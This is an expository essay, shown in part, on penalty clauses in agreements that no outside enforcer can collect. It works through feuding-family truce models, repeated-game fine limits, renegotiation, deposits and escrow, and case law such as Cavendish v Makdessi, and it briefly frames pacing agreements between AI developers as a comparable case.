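# Agreements with penalty clauses and no outside enforcer: theory, history, experiments and AI developers

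## What a penalty clause does, and what is missing when nobody can collect it

A penalty clause is a term in an agreement that fixes in advance what a party owes if it breaks the agreement, regardless of how much harm the breach does. In an ordinary contract, if the party in breach does not pay, the other party can sue, and officers of the court can take the money. But feuding families, sovereign states, and firms that could not or would not sue one another have also written fixed penalties into agreements that no court would enforce. AI developers would be in a similar position if they made a pacing agreement, a promise to limit how fast they build more capable systems, and no court or regulator enforced it.

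Suppose two feuding families agree to a truce, and each promises to give the other a hundred cattle if one of its own people breaks the truce. No court can enforce the agreement. If one family then raids the other for plunder, it owes a hundred cattle but has no obvious reason to hand them over. It has just shown that it breaks promises when it gains by doing so, and the penalty is only another promise. If nothing but the family's word backs the penalty, the penalty needs enforcing as much as the truce did.

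Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants without the sword are merely words" (in the modernised wording of Early Modern Texts). Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, cite Hobbes for the tradition behind the economist's picture of markets, in which trade would be impossible without a "third-party enforcer". This is an outsider who can make a party pay or perform against its will. Klein and Leffler doubted that trade always needs one, and proposed the customer's threat to buy elsewhere as a substitute.

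### The truce in numbers

Suppose each family gets 3 if both keep the truce and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that family gets 5 and the other gets 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the same four payoffs in his computer tournaments. They make the truce a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. A family that breaks the truce gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. Two families who reason this way both break the truce and get 1 each.

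Game theorists call such a game non-cooperative, which means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains, that the players have no way to make a binding agreement. A penalty that somebody will certainly collect gives them a way to make one. Here, a family that breaks the agreement pays a penalty, F, to the other family. The table shows one family's payoffs without a penalty and with a collected penalty of 3.

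| | No penalty, other keeps | No penalty, other breaks | F = 3, other keeps | F = 3, other breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the truce | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Break the truce | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With F at 3, a family that breaks the truce alone keeps 5 − 3 = 2, and the other family receives 3 in compensation. If both break it, the penalties cancel and each family gets 1. Keeping the truce is now better whatever the other family does.

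Any penalty above 2 has this effect, because a family gains 2 (5 − 3) by breaking the truce while the other keeps it. With a penalty between 1 and 2, a family does better to keep the truce if it expects the other to break it, but still does better to break it if it expects the other to keep it. With a penalty below 1, breaking the truce is better in both cases.

All of this assumes that the victim is certain to collect. If the victim can collect only with probability q, a family that goes by averages compares its gain of 2 with the average penalty, q × F. A penalty of 100 collected one time in a hundred averages 1, which is too little to deter the family. Collected three times in a hundred, it averages 3, which is enough. A larger penalty can therefore make up for unreliable collection, up to a point. But if the victim can never collect, q × F is zero however many cattle the families agreed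 on, and the left half of the table describes the truce again.

Working backward from the end of the story leads to the same conclusion. After the raid the breaker holds 5. If it pays a penalty of 3 it has 2, and if it refuses it still has 5. In a single encounter refusing has no other consequences, so the breaker refuses. The other family can work this out before the truce begins, so the promise gives it no reason to hold back from raiding. Adding a second penalty for failing to pay the first would not help, since the breaker can refuse that one too.

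The payoffs leave out conscience and shame, which real families have. (Klein and Leffler likewise assume managers who place no value on honesty for its own sake.) Shame can make a family pay without a collector, but only if paying is no worse than the disgrace of refusing. Suppose a family would feel that disgrace as a loss of 4. It would pay a penalty of 3 to avoid the disgrace, and the prospect of paying would deter it from the raid. It would refuse to pay a penalty of 50 and bear the disgrace instead, so a penalty of 50 deters it exactly as much as a penalty of 4.

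### Agreements that enforce themselves

An agreement can hold even when nobody can collect a penalty, if each party finds it better to keep the agreement than to break it. The economist Lester Telser gave the standard definition of these self-enforcing agreements in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980). Each party decides on its own whether to continue, and it stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Present value is what future gains are worth today, which is less than their face value because they come later and may not come at all.

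The families' truce fails this test if they meet only once, because a family gains 2 by breaking it and has no future peace to lose. If the families expect to live side by side for years, the loss of future peace may outweigh the gain from a raid, and repeated dealings can then enforce the truce in place of a court.

Telser's definition contains no fine. In a chapter also titled *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (1987) states that a party who discovers a violation can only end the agreement. The parties judge for themselves whether a violation took place, and no outsider decides whether it was deliberate or accidental. Ending a truce over a small or possibly accidental breach is a harsh response, because the innocent party also loses the benefits of peace. A penalty clause would provide a milder response, in which the violator pays and the truce continues. But the violator will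 pay only if it values the continued truce more than the payment, so enforcement still depends on the threat of ending the agreement.

"No enforcer" also seldom means no state at all. Klein and Leffler assume that no government or other third party enforces the seller's promise of quality, but that the government does protect property, so customers choose whom to deal with and must pay for what they take. The feuding families have no such protection, so an agreement that would enforce itself between two shops on the same street may fail between the families.

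### Four jobs an outsider may do

Telser (1980) lists what no outsider does in a self-enforcing agreement: enforce it, determine whether a violation took place, assess the damages, impose the penalties. A fixed penalty makes one item on that list unnecessary, because the parties have settled the sum beforehand and nobody has to assess the damage. Of the other three, enforcing the agreement and imposing the penalty come to a single job here, collecting the money, and determining whether a violation took place is a second. Observing conduct and holding a deposit, which the list does not mention separately, bring the number to four:

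1. Observing conduct. A meter reader records how much water a household has used and has no say in what follows.
2. Judging whether there was a breach. An arbitrator hears a builder and a customer argue over whether a leaking roof breaks their contract, and rules for one of them.
3. Holding a deposit. A friend holds the stakes while two others settle a bet.
4. Collecting the penalty. A bailiff takes a debtor's car.

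One outsider may do all four, some, or none. The parties often do the first themselves. In a dispute that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2015, the firm ParkingEye managed a retail car park, where its notices set a charge of £85 for staying longer than two hours. A driver, Mr Beavis, overstayed by almost an hour and refused to pay. ParkingEye, a party to the bargain, could establish for itself when he had come and gone, but it needed a court to rule that he owed the money.

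The parties to a contract can often see things about each other's performance that they could never prove to a court, and economists who study contracts commonly assume this. In Klein and Leffler's example, a customer knows at once that a hamburger tastes bad, but a judge would have great difficulty establishing it. An outsider with the power to collect a penalty is of little use in such cases, because it cannot tell when one is owed. A court may also be able to judge but not collect, as when it rules against a foreign debtor who owns nothing in the country.

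Unlike collecting a penalty, holding a deposit begins before anyone has broken the agreement. The sale behind the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV (Appellant) v Talal El Makdessi (Respondent)* (2015), which the Court decided together with the parking case, included a payment of $31.5 million into escrow, where a neutral holder would keep it and release it in four instalments as the acquired companies went through a restructuring. Neither side had to trust the other with that money in the meantime. A deposit can therefore remove the need for a bailiff, but someone still has to decide when the holder should release the money.

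### What courts do with penalty clauses

Even if the two families had a court in the valley, it might not collect whatever penalty they wrote in. Courts in common-law countries, including England and the United States, enforce only some of the sums that parties choose.

England's common-law courts once enforced penalties to the letter. By the beginning of the sixteenth century people were using the penal bond, a promise under seal to pay a stated sum, which lapsed if the signer performed some other duty. The holder could sue for the whole sum without proving any loss, and could set it far above the loss. The Court of Chancery, which applied the more flexible rules of equity, treated the bond only as security and limited the creditor to his real damages, with interest and costs. By the end of the eighteenth century the common-law courts were doing the same under statutes of 1696 and 1705.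 During the nineteenth century judges settled on the rule that they would enforce a genuine advance estimate of loss, but not a sum out of all proportion to any likely loss.

In *Cavendish* the UK Supreme Court restated the test. A clause is a penalty if the burden it puts on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the innocent party has in seeing the contract performed. That interest may go beyond compensation, but the innocent party has "no proper interest in simply punishing the defaulter". If the clause fails the test, the court disregards it entirely and awards ordinary damages for the loss the innocent party can prove.

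The UK Supreme Court upheld the disputed clauses in both cases, which shows how much the test allows. Mr Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in a large advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he did compete, he would lose the last two instalments of the price, and the buyer could make him sell his remaining shares at a price that left out goodwill. These terms did not measure the buyer's loss, but the Court reasoned that the buyer had paid for goodwill that depended on his loyalty. The £85 parking charge did not measure a loss either. The Court allowed it because the landowners had an interest in keeping spaces free for shoppers and the sum was not extravagant compared with charges at other car parks.

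American law on the sale of goods is similar. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that states adopt individually. *Section 2-718*, as enacted by the Massachusetts General Court, lets the parties fix damages in advance at an amount that is reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm, the difficulty of proving loss, and the inconvenience of getting an adequate remedy another way. An unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty. Courts in continental Europe tend to reduce such a sum instead. According to *Enforcement of Penalty Clauses in Civil and Common Law*, common-law judges may declare the clause unenforceable, while civil-law judges may only reduce a grossly excessive amount.

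Although courts refuse to enforce a pure penalty, ordinary damages would deter either family from raiding if a court reliably awarded them. The victim of a raid gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have had under the truce, so its loss is 3. Paying damages of 3 would leave the raider with 2, less than the 3 it would have had by keeping the truce. Compensation is enough here because the victim loses more than the raider gains.

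The difficulty begins when breaches are hard to detect. If the victim can identify the raiders only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 to deter them, which is almost seven times the victim's loss. A common-law judge is likely to regard such a figure with suspicion. In its defense, the parties could cite the Supreme Court, which said that a deterrent purpose does not in itself make a clause penal. It also said there is a strong initial presumption that properly advised parties of comparable bargaining power who have negotiated a contract are the best judges of what is legitimate. The parties could also draft the payment as the price of a permitted act instead of a consequence of breach, which takes it outside the rule against penalties, though courts look at the substance of such a term and not its label. Still, courts would often decline to enforce a very large fixed penalty, the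 sort that rivals reach for when they distrust each other most.

### Ordinary contracts rely on both

Contracts rarely rely only on a court or only on the parties' own interest. In *Using computational methods to distinguish formal and relational enforcement clauses*, Petersen and Elston assembled 10,174 contracts that Danish local and regional governments issued from 2021 to 2025. They sorted enforcement terms into formal ones, which rest on the threat of court sanctions, and relational ones, which rest on norms, reputation and the promise of future business. In a random sample of 500 contracts, 82.0 per cent of the enforcement terms were formal, 15.6 per cent relational and 2.3 per cent both. The most common relational terms concerned extending or renewing the contract. Petersen and Elston call these results preliminary because a language model coded the terms and they have not finished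 validating the coding.

The formal share probably overstates how much these governments depend on judges. The largest group of formal terms covers termination and serious breach, but a buyer can often end a contract without going to court. Telser, like Klein and Leffler, treats ending the relationship as the sanction that needs no outsider. Written terms are also a poor guide to what the parties do when something goes wrong. Klein and Leffler cite the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, who found in 1963 that firms very rarely relied on threats of legal sanctions and mostly kept their promises for fear of losing future business. They call his evidence for the second finding sketchy.

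## Two parties who deal repeatedly: how large a fine can be sustained

Suppose now that the two feuding families live in the same valley and face the same choice every year. As before, each family gets 3 if both keep the truce and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that family gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whether the truce can hold depends on how much weight a family considering a raid gives to later years.

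Economists measure that weight with the discount factor, written δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much a payoff one period from now is worth today. It is lower when a party is less patient or the relationship is more likely to end. If a family values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's, and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the families will still be neighbours, its δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. A payoff of 3 next year is then worth about 2.7 today.

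### Breakdown as the only sanction

Without a fine, the families agree that any raid ends the truce for good. After this breakdown, each acts as if there had never been an agreement and gets 1 a year. A family that keeps the truce forever gets 3 a year, worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A family that raids gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, keeping the truce is worth 30 and raiding is worth 14.

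The raider gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3), and those later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. The truce holds if the losses are at least as large as the gain:

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

Each family has a reason to carry out this threat once the truce has ended. If it expects the other to raid every year, it gets 1 by raiding too and 0 by holding back.

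### Adding a fine

Now suppose the families add a penalty to the truce. A family that raids must pay the other a fine F at the start of the next year, and the truce then resumes. If the raiding family refuses to pay, the truce ends permanently.

The fine deters a raid only if it costs the raider at least the 2 gained from raiding. The raider pays a year later, so a fine of F costs δF in today's terms and must satisfy δF ≥ 2, or F ≥ 2/δ.

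The raider must also be willing to pay the fine. If it pays, it gets 3 a year from then on, worth 3/(1 − δ), and if it refuses, it gets 1 a year, worth 1/(1 − δ). It pays only if the fine is no larger than the difference, so F ≤ 2/(1 − δ). This upper limit is the payable fine, the largest penalty a party will pay to keep the agreement going.

| Discount factor δ | Smallest fine that deters, 2/δ | Payable fine, 2/(1 − δ) |
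|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 3.3 (no fine works) |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 200 |

At δ = 0.9 any fine between about 2.2 and 20 works. Below δ = 1/2 no fine works, because every fine large enough to deter a raid is more than the raider would be willing to pay. The threshold is the same as before because breakdown is the worst that can happen to a family that refuses to pay, so a fine can never hurt it more than breakdown would. In this game, therefore, a fine cannot sustain a truce that the threat of breakdown could not sustain on its own.

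Suppose the families write a fine of 1,000 into the clause while δ is 0.9. A family that has raided would lose only 20 if the agreement broke down, so it refuses to pay. The clause still deters raids, but only through the threat of ending the agreement, so it deters exactly as much as a fine of 20. For a family to pay the full 1,000, δ would have to be 0.998.

The largest fine a side would actually pay also limits how much temptation a truce can withstand. A fine of 20 next year is worth 18 today, so if a raid would bring in more than 18 beyond the usual 3, writing a larger fine into the clause would not prevent it.

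Paying the fine in instalments lowers the limit. A family that must pay every year has less to lose if the agreement breaks down, so it is more tempted to raid again. At δ = 0.9, a family can owe at most 1.78 a year for ever before a new raid becomes worthwhile. Those payments are worth 17.8 at the time of the first instalment, compared with a limit of 20 for a single payment.

### What the fine still adds

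Even if a fine adds no deterrence, it can help a truce survive a raid that the elders did not want. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-ten chance that a hothead raids against his elders' wishes, and that he is equally likely to come from either family. In such a year one family gets 5 and the other 0, an average of 2.5. If any raid ends the truce for good, the truce is worth about 20 to each family at δ = 0.9. If the hothead's family pays a fine and the truce resumes, it is worth 29.5. The families do not have to agree on whether the elders knew of the raid, since the fine is due either way.

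Unlike breakdown, a fine also compensates the victim. At δ = 0.9, a fine of 3.33 paid a year later fully covers the victim's loss of 3 and is well within the range that the raider will pay.

Writing down the figure also lets both families know when the matter is closed. Without a written figure, the raider might offer 3 in good faith while the victim regards anything under 8 as an insult, and the truce could collapse even though both families wanted to save it.

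When the parties gain unequally from an agreement, regular payments, as opposed to fines, can sometimes sustain it where the threat of breakdown alone could not. Suppose δ is 2/3 and each family would still gain 2 by a raid, but peace brings one family 3 a year more than breakdown does and brings the other, which lives largely by raiding, only 0.5 more. The second family's future losses from breakdown are worth just 1 today, less than the 2 it would gain by a raid, so it raids. If the first family pays it 1 a year for as long as the truce lasts, those losses rise to 3 and it keeps the peace. The first family still gains 2 a year from the truce after paying, which is enough to stop it from raiding too.

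### The same limit in other agreements

The same calculation works with other numbers. Let g be what a party gains at once by a breach, and s what it loses in each later period if the agreement breaks down. A fine works if it is between g/δ and s/(1 − δ), and such a fine exists if δ is at least g/(g + s). The more a party would lose without the agreement, the larger the fine it will pay to keep it.

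Economists have proved much more general versions. Dilip Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) showed that, to check whether threats can sustain a plan, one need only consider a single punishment for each player, the worst credible one, and apply it to every offence. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) studied agreements between a party that pays and a party that works, with no court to enforce them. It found that the best agreement can often have the same terms in every period, and that the need for self-enforcement limits how much the parties can promise to pay. When the payer cannot observe the worker's effort directly, the best agreement has only two levels of pay, which resembles a clause under which a party owes either the fine or nothing.

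Goldlücke and Kranz (2011), in *Infinitely Repeated Games with Public Monitoring and Monetary Transfers*, gave the limit for any number of players and any finite set of actions. If a player averages u per period under the agreement and v when the others punish it, the most it will ever pay at the end of a period is

δ/(1 − δ) × (u − v).

For the families, u is 3 and v is 1, so at δ = 0.9 the limit is 18. A payment at the start of the next year is discounted by one year, so its limit is 18/0.9 = 20, which matches the earlier figure.

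Goldlücke and Kranz also proved that the parties can enforce fines without permanent breakdown. A player that refuses to pay can face one period of punishment and then another demand for payment. If it then pays, cooperation resumes. In the valley, a family that refused a fine would face one year of raids and then a demand for 20. At δ = 0.9, this is exactly as bad for the family as permanent breakdown, but the truce survives if the family pays.

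In some games the parties can do worse to each other than end the agreement. In one of the paper's examples, taken from Abreu, two firms earn 10 each if both restrict output and 7 each in ordinary competition, while a firm that cheats on the restriction earns 15. If ordinary competition is the only punishment, δ has to be at least 5/8. But a firm can also flood the market for one period, at some cost to itself, and the prospect of this can push the cheat's average earnings down to 0, which lowers the required δ to 1/3. At δ = 0.4, the largest fine the cheat would pay rises from 2 to 6.7, and a fine of 5 is enough to cancel the gain from cheating. The families can't punish each other more harshly than by ending the agreement, because either can guarantee itself 1 a year by raiding, whatever the other does.

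These calculations assume that the parties know what the relationship is worth to each of them. Suppose one family has a secret ally and would get 2.5 a year after a breakdown instead of 1. At δ = 0.9 the largest fine it would pay is 5 instead of 20, so it would sign a clause for 10 and later refuse to pay. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac 2012) analyses this problem when only the paying party knows how good its alternatives are. If that party also has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its alternatives, so that the other side believes its large promises, and then break them.

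### When the parties can talk again

Permanent breakdown hurts the victim as well as the offender. At δ = 0.9, a family that has been raided and then refused its fine loses a further 20 by carrying out the threat. Both families would do better to forget the raid and restart the truce. But if the raider expects this, it has no reason to pay the fine, and so no reason not to raid. Renegotiation, a new bargain after a breach that softens or cancels the penalty, can therefore make a threat ineffective even if it looked credible when the families agreed on it.

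Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a test for this in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). An agreement fails if, after some breach, it requires a course of action that both parties would prefer to replace with another that the same agreement provides for. Permanent breakdown fails the test because both families would rather go back to peace. A punishment passes if the victim benefits enough from it not to want to cancel it. Eric van Damme showed in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1989) that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation with such punishments.

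In the valley, the raider might have to leave its herds unguarded for a year while the other family raids them. The raider gets 0 that year and the victim gets 5, so the victim will not agree to waive the punishment and take the usual 3. The raider's loss of 3 next year is worth 3δ today, which offsets its gain of 2 from raiding if δ is at least 2/3. The raider submits because resisting would bring it only 1 this year, and it would still face the same punishment afterwards.

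A fine paid to the victim has the same advantage, since the victim wants the money. Its weak point is the response to a raider who refuses to pay. Even the year of unguarded herds leaves the families with 5 between them instead of 6, so if they can pay each other, they can bargain to avoid it. A refusal would therefore lead to more talks, and the outcome would depend on which family could hold out longer.

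Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020), in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, built such talks into their model. The parties bargain at the start of every period, and each gets what it would have had without a deal plus a fixed share of what the deal adds. In their main example a worker can make an effort that costs her β and is worth 1 to the manager. If she slacks, a monitor catches her with probability μ. If the parties could commit themselves to permanent breakdown, she would make the effort as long as

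β ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × μ(1 − β).

This is the families' condition again: the gain from a breach must not exceed the future loss multiplied by the chance of detection. In a draft of the same paper, Miller, Olsen and Watson (2017) gave the condition for parties who can renegotiate:

β ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × μ[π(1 − β) − (β/μ − β)],

where π is the worker's share of bargaining power. The loss that the manager can threaten is smaller for two reasons. The worker can lose only her share of what a deal adds, and the term β/μ − β is a benefit that she keeps even when the manager treats her as badly as the agreement allows, because the monitor is imperfect.

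With the values the draft uses for its diagrams (β = 1/4 and δ = 3/4), a monitor that catches slacking one time in nine is good enough if breakdown is permanent, but it has to catch slacking 53 per cent of the time if the parties can renegotiate and have equal bargaining power.

### When both know the last period

Suppose the families know that one of them will leave the valley in ten years. In the tenth year neither has any future peace to lose, so both raid. At the start of that year, a family that owes a fine for a raid in the ninth gains nothing by paying, because the other will raid it anyway. It will therefore pay no fine, so nothing deters a raid in the ninth year either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year and so on back to the first, so the truce fails from the start, even though both families would have gained a good deal from ten years of peace.

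The argument holds only if both families can foresee a last period. If they know only that the relationship may end in any given year, the risk lowers δ, but not to zero. If the families value next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's and expect to remain neighbours with probability 0.6, their δ is 0.57, the largest fine they would pay is about 4.7 and the smallest fine that deters is 3.5. If the probability falls to 0.5, their δ is 0.475 and no fine they would pay is large enough to deter.

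A fine may therefore become too large to sustain partway through an agreement. Families that set the fine at 15 when δ was 0.9 would have to lower it if one of them began to talk of leaving. Otherwise, the next raid would end the truce. A deposit that a family gets back only at the end would give it something to lose in the final year.

### When the evidence is unreliable

Raiders often get away unseen. If the victim can identify them only with probability μ, the average fine has to cover the gain, so deterrence requires F ≥ 2/(δμ). The largest fine a family will pay stays the same. At δ = 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of identification, the fine would have to be at least 22.2, but nobody will pay more than 20. Without a collector, a larger fine can make up for poor detection only up to that limit. Beyond it, the families need better evidence or a longer relationship.

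Evidence can also point to a raid that never happened. Goldlücke and Kranz analyzed a prisoner's dilemma in which the players never see each other's actions and rely on signals that may be wrong. Some signals point to a particular player, and others suggest only that somebody cheated.

If the evidence points to one family, such as tracks leading to its farm, that family can pay the other. Sometimes the evidence will be wrong and an innocent family will pay, but the other family receives the payment, so the two together lose nothing. Over the years, such mistakes roughly cancel out for each family.

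Suppose instead that the only sign of a raid is a dead sheep on the common pasture. In a year without raids, a wolf has a 10 per cent chance of killing one. A raid by either family raises the chance of a dead sheep to 60 per cent. To deter both families, both must lose something when a sheep is found dead. No payment between them can achieve this, because whatever one family pays, the other receives.

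They can manage it if, at the end of any year with a dead sheep, each destroys 4 or gives it to somebody outside the valley. Economists call this burning money. A raid raises a family's chance of losing 4 by 50 percentage points, so the raider loses an extra 2 on average, which cancels the gain from the raid. But the families also give up the 4 when the wolf kills a sheep. Each loses 0.4 a year on average this way, which lowers the truce's value to each family from 3 a year to 2.6.

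### When the accuser receives the fine

In both of these cases the two families see the same evidence, but often only the victim knows whether a theft took place. Suppose that each family counts its own cattle, and that the other must pay a fine of 3 whenever the owner reports a theft. A family can then collect 3 by reporting a theft that never happened. Even though the accused family knows it took nothing, at δ = 0.9 it would rather pay 3 than let the truce end and lose 20, at least the first time. If it has to pay every year, it gains nothing from peace and does better to let the truce end.

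MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation*, studied the same problem between an employer and a worker whose performance the employer judges subjectively. If the employer saves money by calling the work bad, it has a reason to call good work bad. MacLeod concluded, in a passage that Lang (2023) quotes, that no contract can elicit an honest opinion if one party receives whatever the other pays (a "budget-balancing" contract).

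The accuser will report honestly only if it gets the same amount whether or not it accuses. With two parties and no leakage, the accuser gets what the accused pays. The accused must therefore also pay the same amount whatever the accuser reports, so the payment cannot deter it from breaking the agreement.

The parties can remove the accuser's financial reason to lie by requiring the accused to pay the fine to an outsider or destroy the money. An employer can do the equivalent by committing to pay out the same total every year. The worker receives all of it after a good report, and part of it goes to a third party after a bad one, so the employer saves nothing by reporting unfairly.

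Under this remedy, the parties lose money whenever a fine falls due. The victim of a real theft gets no compensation, and an honest mistake takes money from the pair that would otherwise have stayed between them. The accuser has no financial reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so a family that dislikes its neighbours can falsely accuse them out of spite at no cost to itself.

The remedy also gives the families a reason to make a private deal. If a guilty family owes 5 to an outsider, it could offer the victim 3 to withdraw the accusation, and both families would be better off. If guilty families can usually settle this way, accusing becomes profitable again, and false accusations return. Goldlücke and Kranz suggested that an agreement that can survive renegotiation should, at a minimum, never require anyone to burn money. Parties who can reopen their bargain at any time therefore cannot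 count on the standard remedy for false accusations. An outsider could prevent the private deal by holding the money and refusing to release it on the two parties' word, or by judging whether the theft took place.

Telser's sanction of ending the relationship works similarly to burning money, because the accuser will not invent a breach to end an agreement it values.

### Courts and self-enforcement together

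An outsider can help even if it can enforce only part of an agreement. In the example of Watson and colleagues, a court or another outsider can hold the parties to an agreed level of monitoring, perhaps through a third party they hire to watch the worker. No outsider can compel the worker to make an effort, but better monitoring makes it more likely that she will lose something by slacking, which allows an agreement to hold that would otherwise fail.

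The best contract in that example prescribes mild monitoring for the current period and intense monitoring for every period after it. When the next period arrives, the parties renegotiate and write the same contract again, which postpones the intense monitoring. Intense monitoring, which is expensive, therefore happens only if the talks fail. Its purpose is to change what each party can expect if there is no deal, so that a worker who has slacked can lose more. Watson and colleagues see the same pattern in organisations that have strict formal rules on attendance but routinely let employees bend them. A strict term may therefore be useful even if the parties almost always waive it.

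A court can also weaken a self-enforcing agreement by making breakdown less harmful to the parties. If legal protection raised each family's payoff after breakdown from 1 to 2.5, the payable fine at δ = 0.9 would fall from 20 to 5. In the model of Watson, Miller and Olsen, by contrast, better outside enforcement always complements self-enforcement, because after a breach the parties renegotiate and keep using both rather than relying on the court alone. Which effect is stronger in practice depends on whether people who have fallen out do renegotiate.

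Courts face this problem too. Watson remarks in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement". A bailiff collects a debt because he has his own reasons to do his job, and economists who take his behavior as given do so for convenience.

### Too many possible agreements

The calculations in this section identify agreements that could last, but they don't predict which one two parties will reach, if any. At δ = 0.9, a truce can hold with a fine of 3, with a fine of 19, or with fines that differ between the two families for the same offence. The results of Goldlücke and Kranz imply that the families could use payments at the outset to divide their joint 6 a year in any way that leaves each with at least 1. Raiding every year forever is also stable, because a family that expects to be raided does best to raid.

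Some theorists narrow the range by assuming more about how people bargain. Watson, Miller and Olsen assume that the parties always agree on a plan that makes their joint payoff as large as their incentives allow, and that each side's bargaining power never changes. These assumptions are reasonable for a manager and a worker who talk every week, but much less so for families with a history of killing each other, who may never even meet. We have to look to history and experiments to see whether people in that position agree to a truce and pay the fines they have promised.

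## Hostages, deposits and automatic contracts as substitutes for an enforcer

Two families who will meet only once have no future peace to lose, so neither would pay a fine after a raid. They can still make a penalty effective if each gives up control of something valuable before it has a chance to raid. The penalty then doesn't depend on the raider's willingness to pay, because the raider no longer controls the payment.

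The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the reasoning behind such commitments. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he pointed out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. His extreme case is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but has no reason to believe the prisoner's promise not to inform on him. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to an act that exposed him to blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then reveal it if the prisoner talked.

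In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) wrote that enforcement needs at least an authority that can punish and a way to tell when punishment is due. Security that a party hands over in advance can replace the authority, but it does not help detect a breach.

### Ways to give up control

In *Contract Law and the State of Nature* (1985), the legal scholar Anthony Kronman discusses promises between parties with no state to enforce them. Such parties can hand over hostages or money, restrict their own future choices, or merge their interests.

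Tying one's hands means making a breach impossible or pointless. In one of Schelling's examples, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. They then need nobody to judge breaches, hold deposits or collect penalties, only someone to check that the island is really unusable. But they also lose whatever else the island was good for, just as the families would lose their herds if they ended cattle raiding by giving up cattle.

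Merging interests is less destructive. Schelling mentions rival firms that exchange shares. Suppose each family owns a fraction k of whatever the other gets. A lone raider, who used to get 5, would now keep 5(1 − k). If k is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 that peace brings, so the temptation to raid would disappear. But the raider would have to hand over the other family's share of the plunder, and in a valley without courts nobody can enforce that promise either. Firms can rely on shares because the law makes companies respect their shareholders' rights.

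### A deposit with a neutral holder

Suppose instead that each family gives a deposit of D to a monastery before the truce begins. The monks return both deposits if both families keep the truce. If one family raids, the monks give its deposit to the other.

If the other family keeps the truce, a family gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 − D by raiding. If the other family raids, a family gets D, the raider's deposit, by keeping the truce and 1 by raiding in return. Any deposit above 2 therefore makes it better to keep the truce whatever the other family does. This calculation does not involve the discount factor δ, so it holds even if the families are strangers who never expect to meet again.

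A family that means to raid anyway gains nothing by posting a deposit below 2, and loses the deposit when it raids. Schelling notes that a party avoids a self-imposed penalty too small to change its choice, because the penalty is only a loss.

Deposits and fines also have different size limits. At δ = 0.9, a family would pay a fine of at most 20, because that is what future peace is worth to it. A deposit can be as large as a family can raise beforehand, but the family can't use its cattle while the monks have them. If the lost use is worth 5 per cent of the cattle's value, a family that deposits 3 loses 0.15 of the 2 it gains from the truce. If the monks identify the raider only one time in ten, the deposit has to exceed 20 and the loss is about 1. If they identify the raider only one time in twenty, the deposit has to exceed 40 and the loss cancels the family's entire gain.

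Parties who cannot raise a large deposit can reduce the temptation to cheat instead. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks a million dollars, so he proposes dividing the contributions into small consecutive payments, with neither party ever risking more than one of them. With a hundred payments of $10,000, a deposit of slightly more than $10,000 would remove the temptation to skip a payment. Without any deposit, the plan has the same weakness as every arrangement with a known last period, and Schelling relies on the early payments to build trust.

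The monastery makes a bailiff unnecessary, but the monks now hold the deposits and judge whether a raid took place. If each family deposits 3, the monks could falsely accuse both and keep all 6. The same risk arises online. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) describes mediators on Silk Road, an online marketplace, who had buyers send cryptocurrency to the mediator's own address. The buyer and seller had to trust the mediator to pass it on after delivery rather than keep it.

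OpenBazaar, a later marketplace, reduced this risk by requiring two of three signatures to release a payment. The buyer, the seller and a mediator they had both accepted each held a digital key. If the buyer and seller agreed, they did not need the mediator. If they disagreed, she could settle the dispute by signing with one of them, but she could not take the money alone. They still had to trust her to judge fairly, because she could sell her signature to one of them.

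### When each side holds the other's security

If the families cannot find a monastery to hold their deposits, each could give its deposit to the other. With money or cattle, this does not work if the families deal with each other only once. When the truce ends, each family does best to keep the deposit it holds, whatever the other family did, and it can excuse this by claiming that the other family raided it. Each family therefore loses D and gains D whether or not it raids, so a raid is as tempting as it was without deposits.

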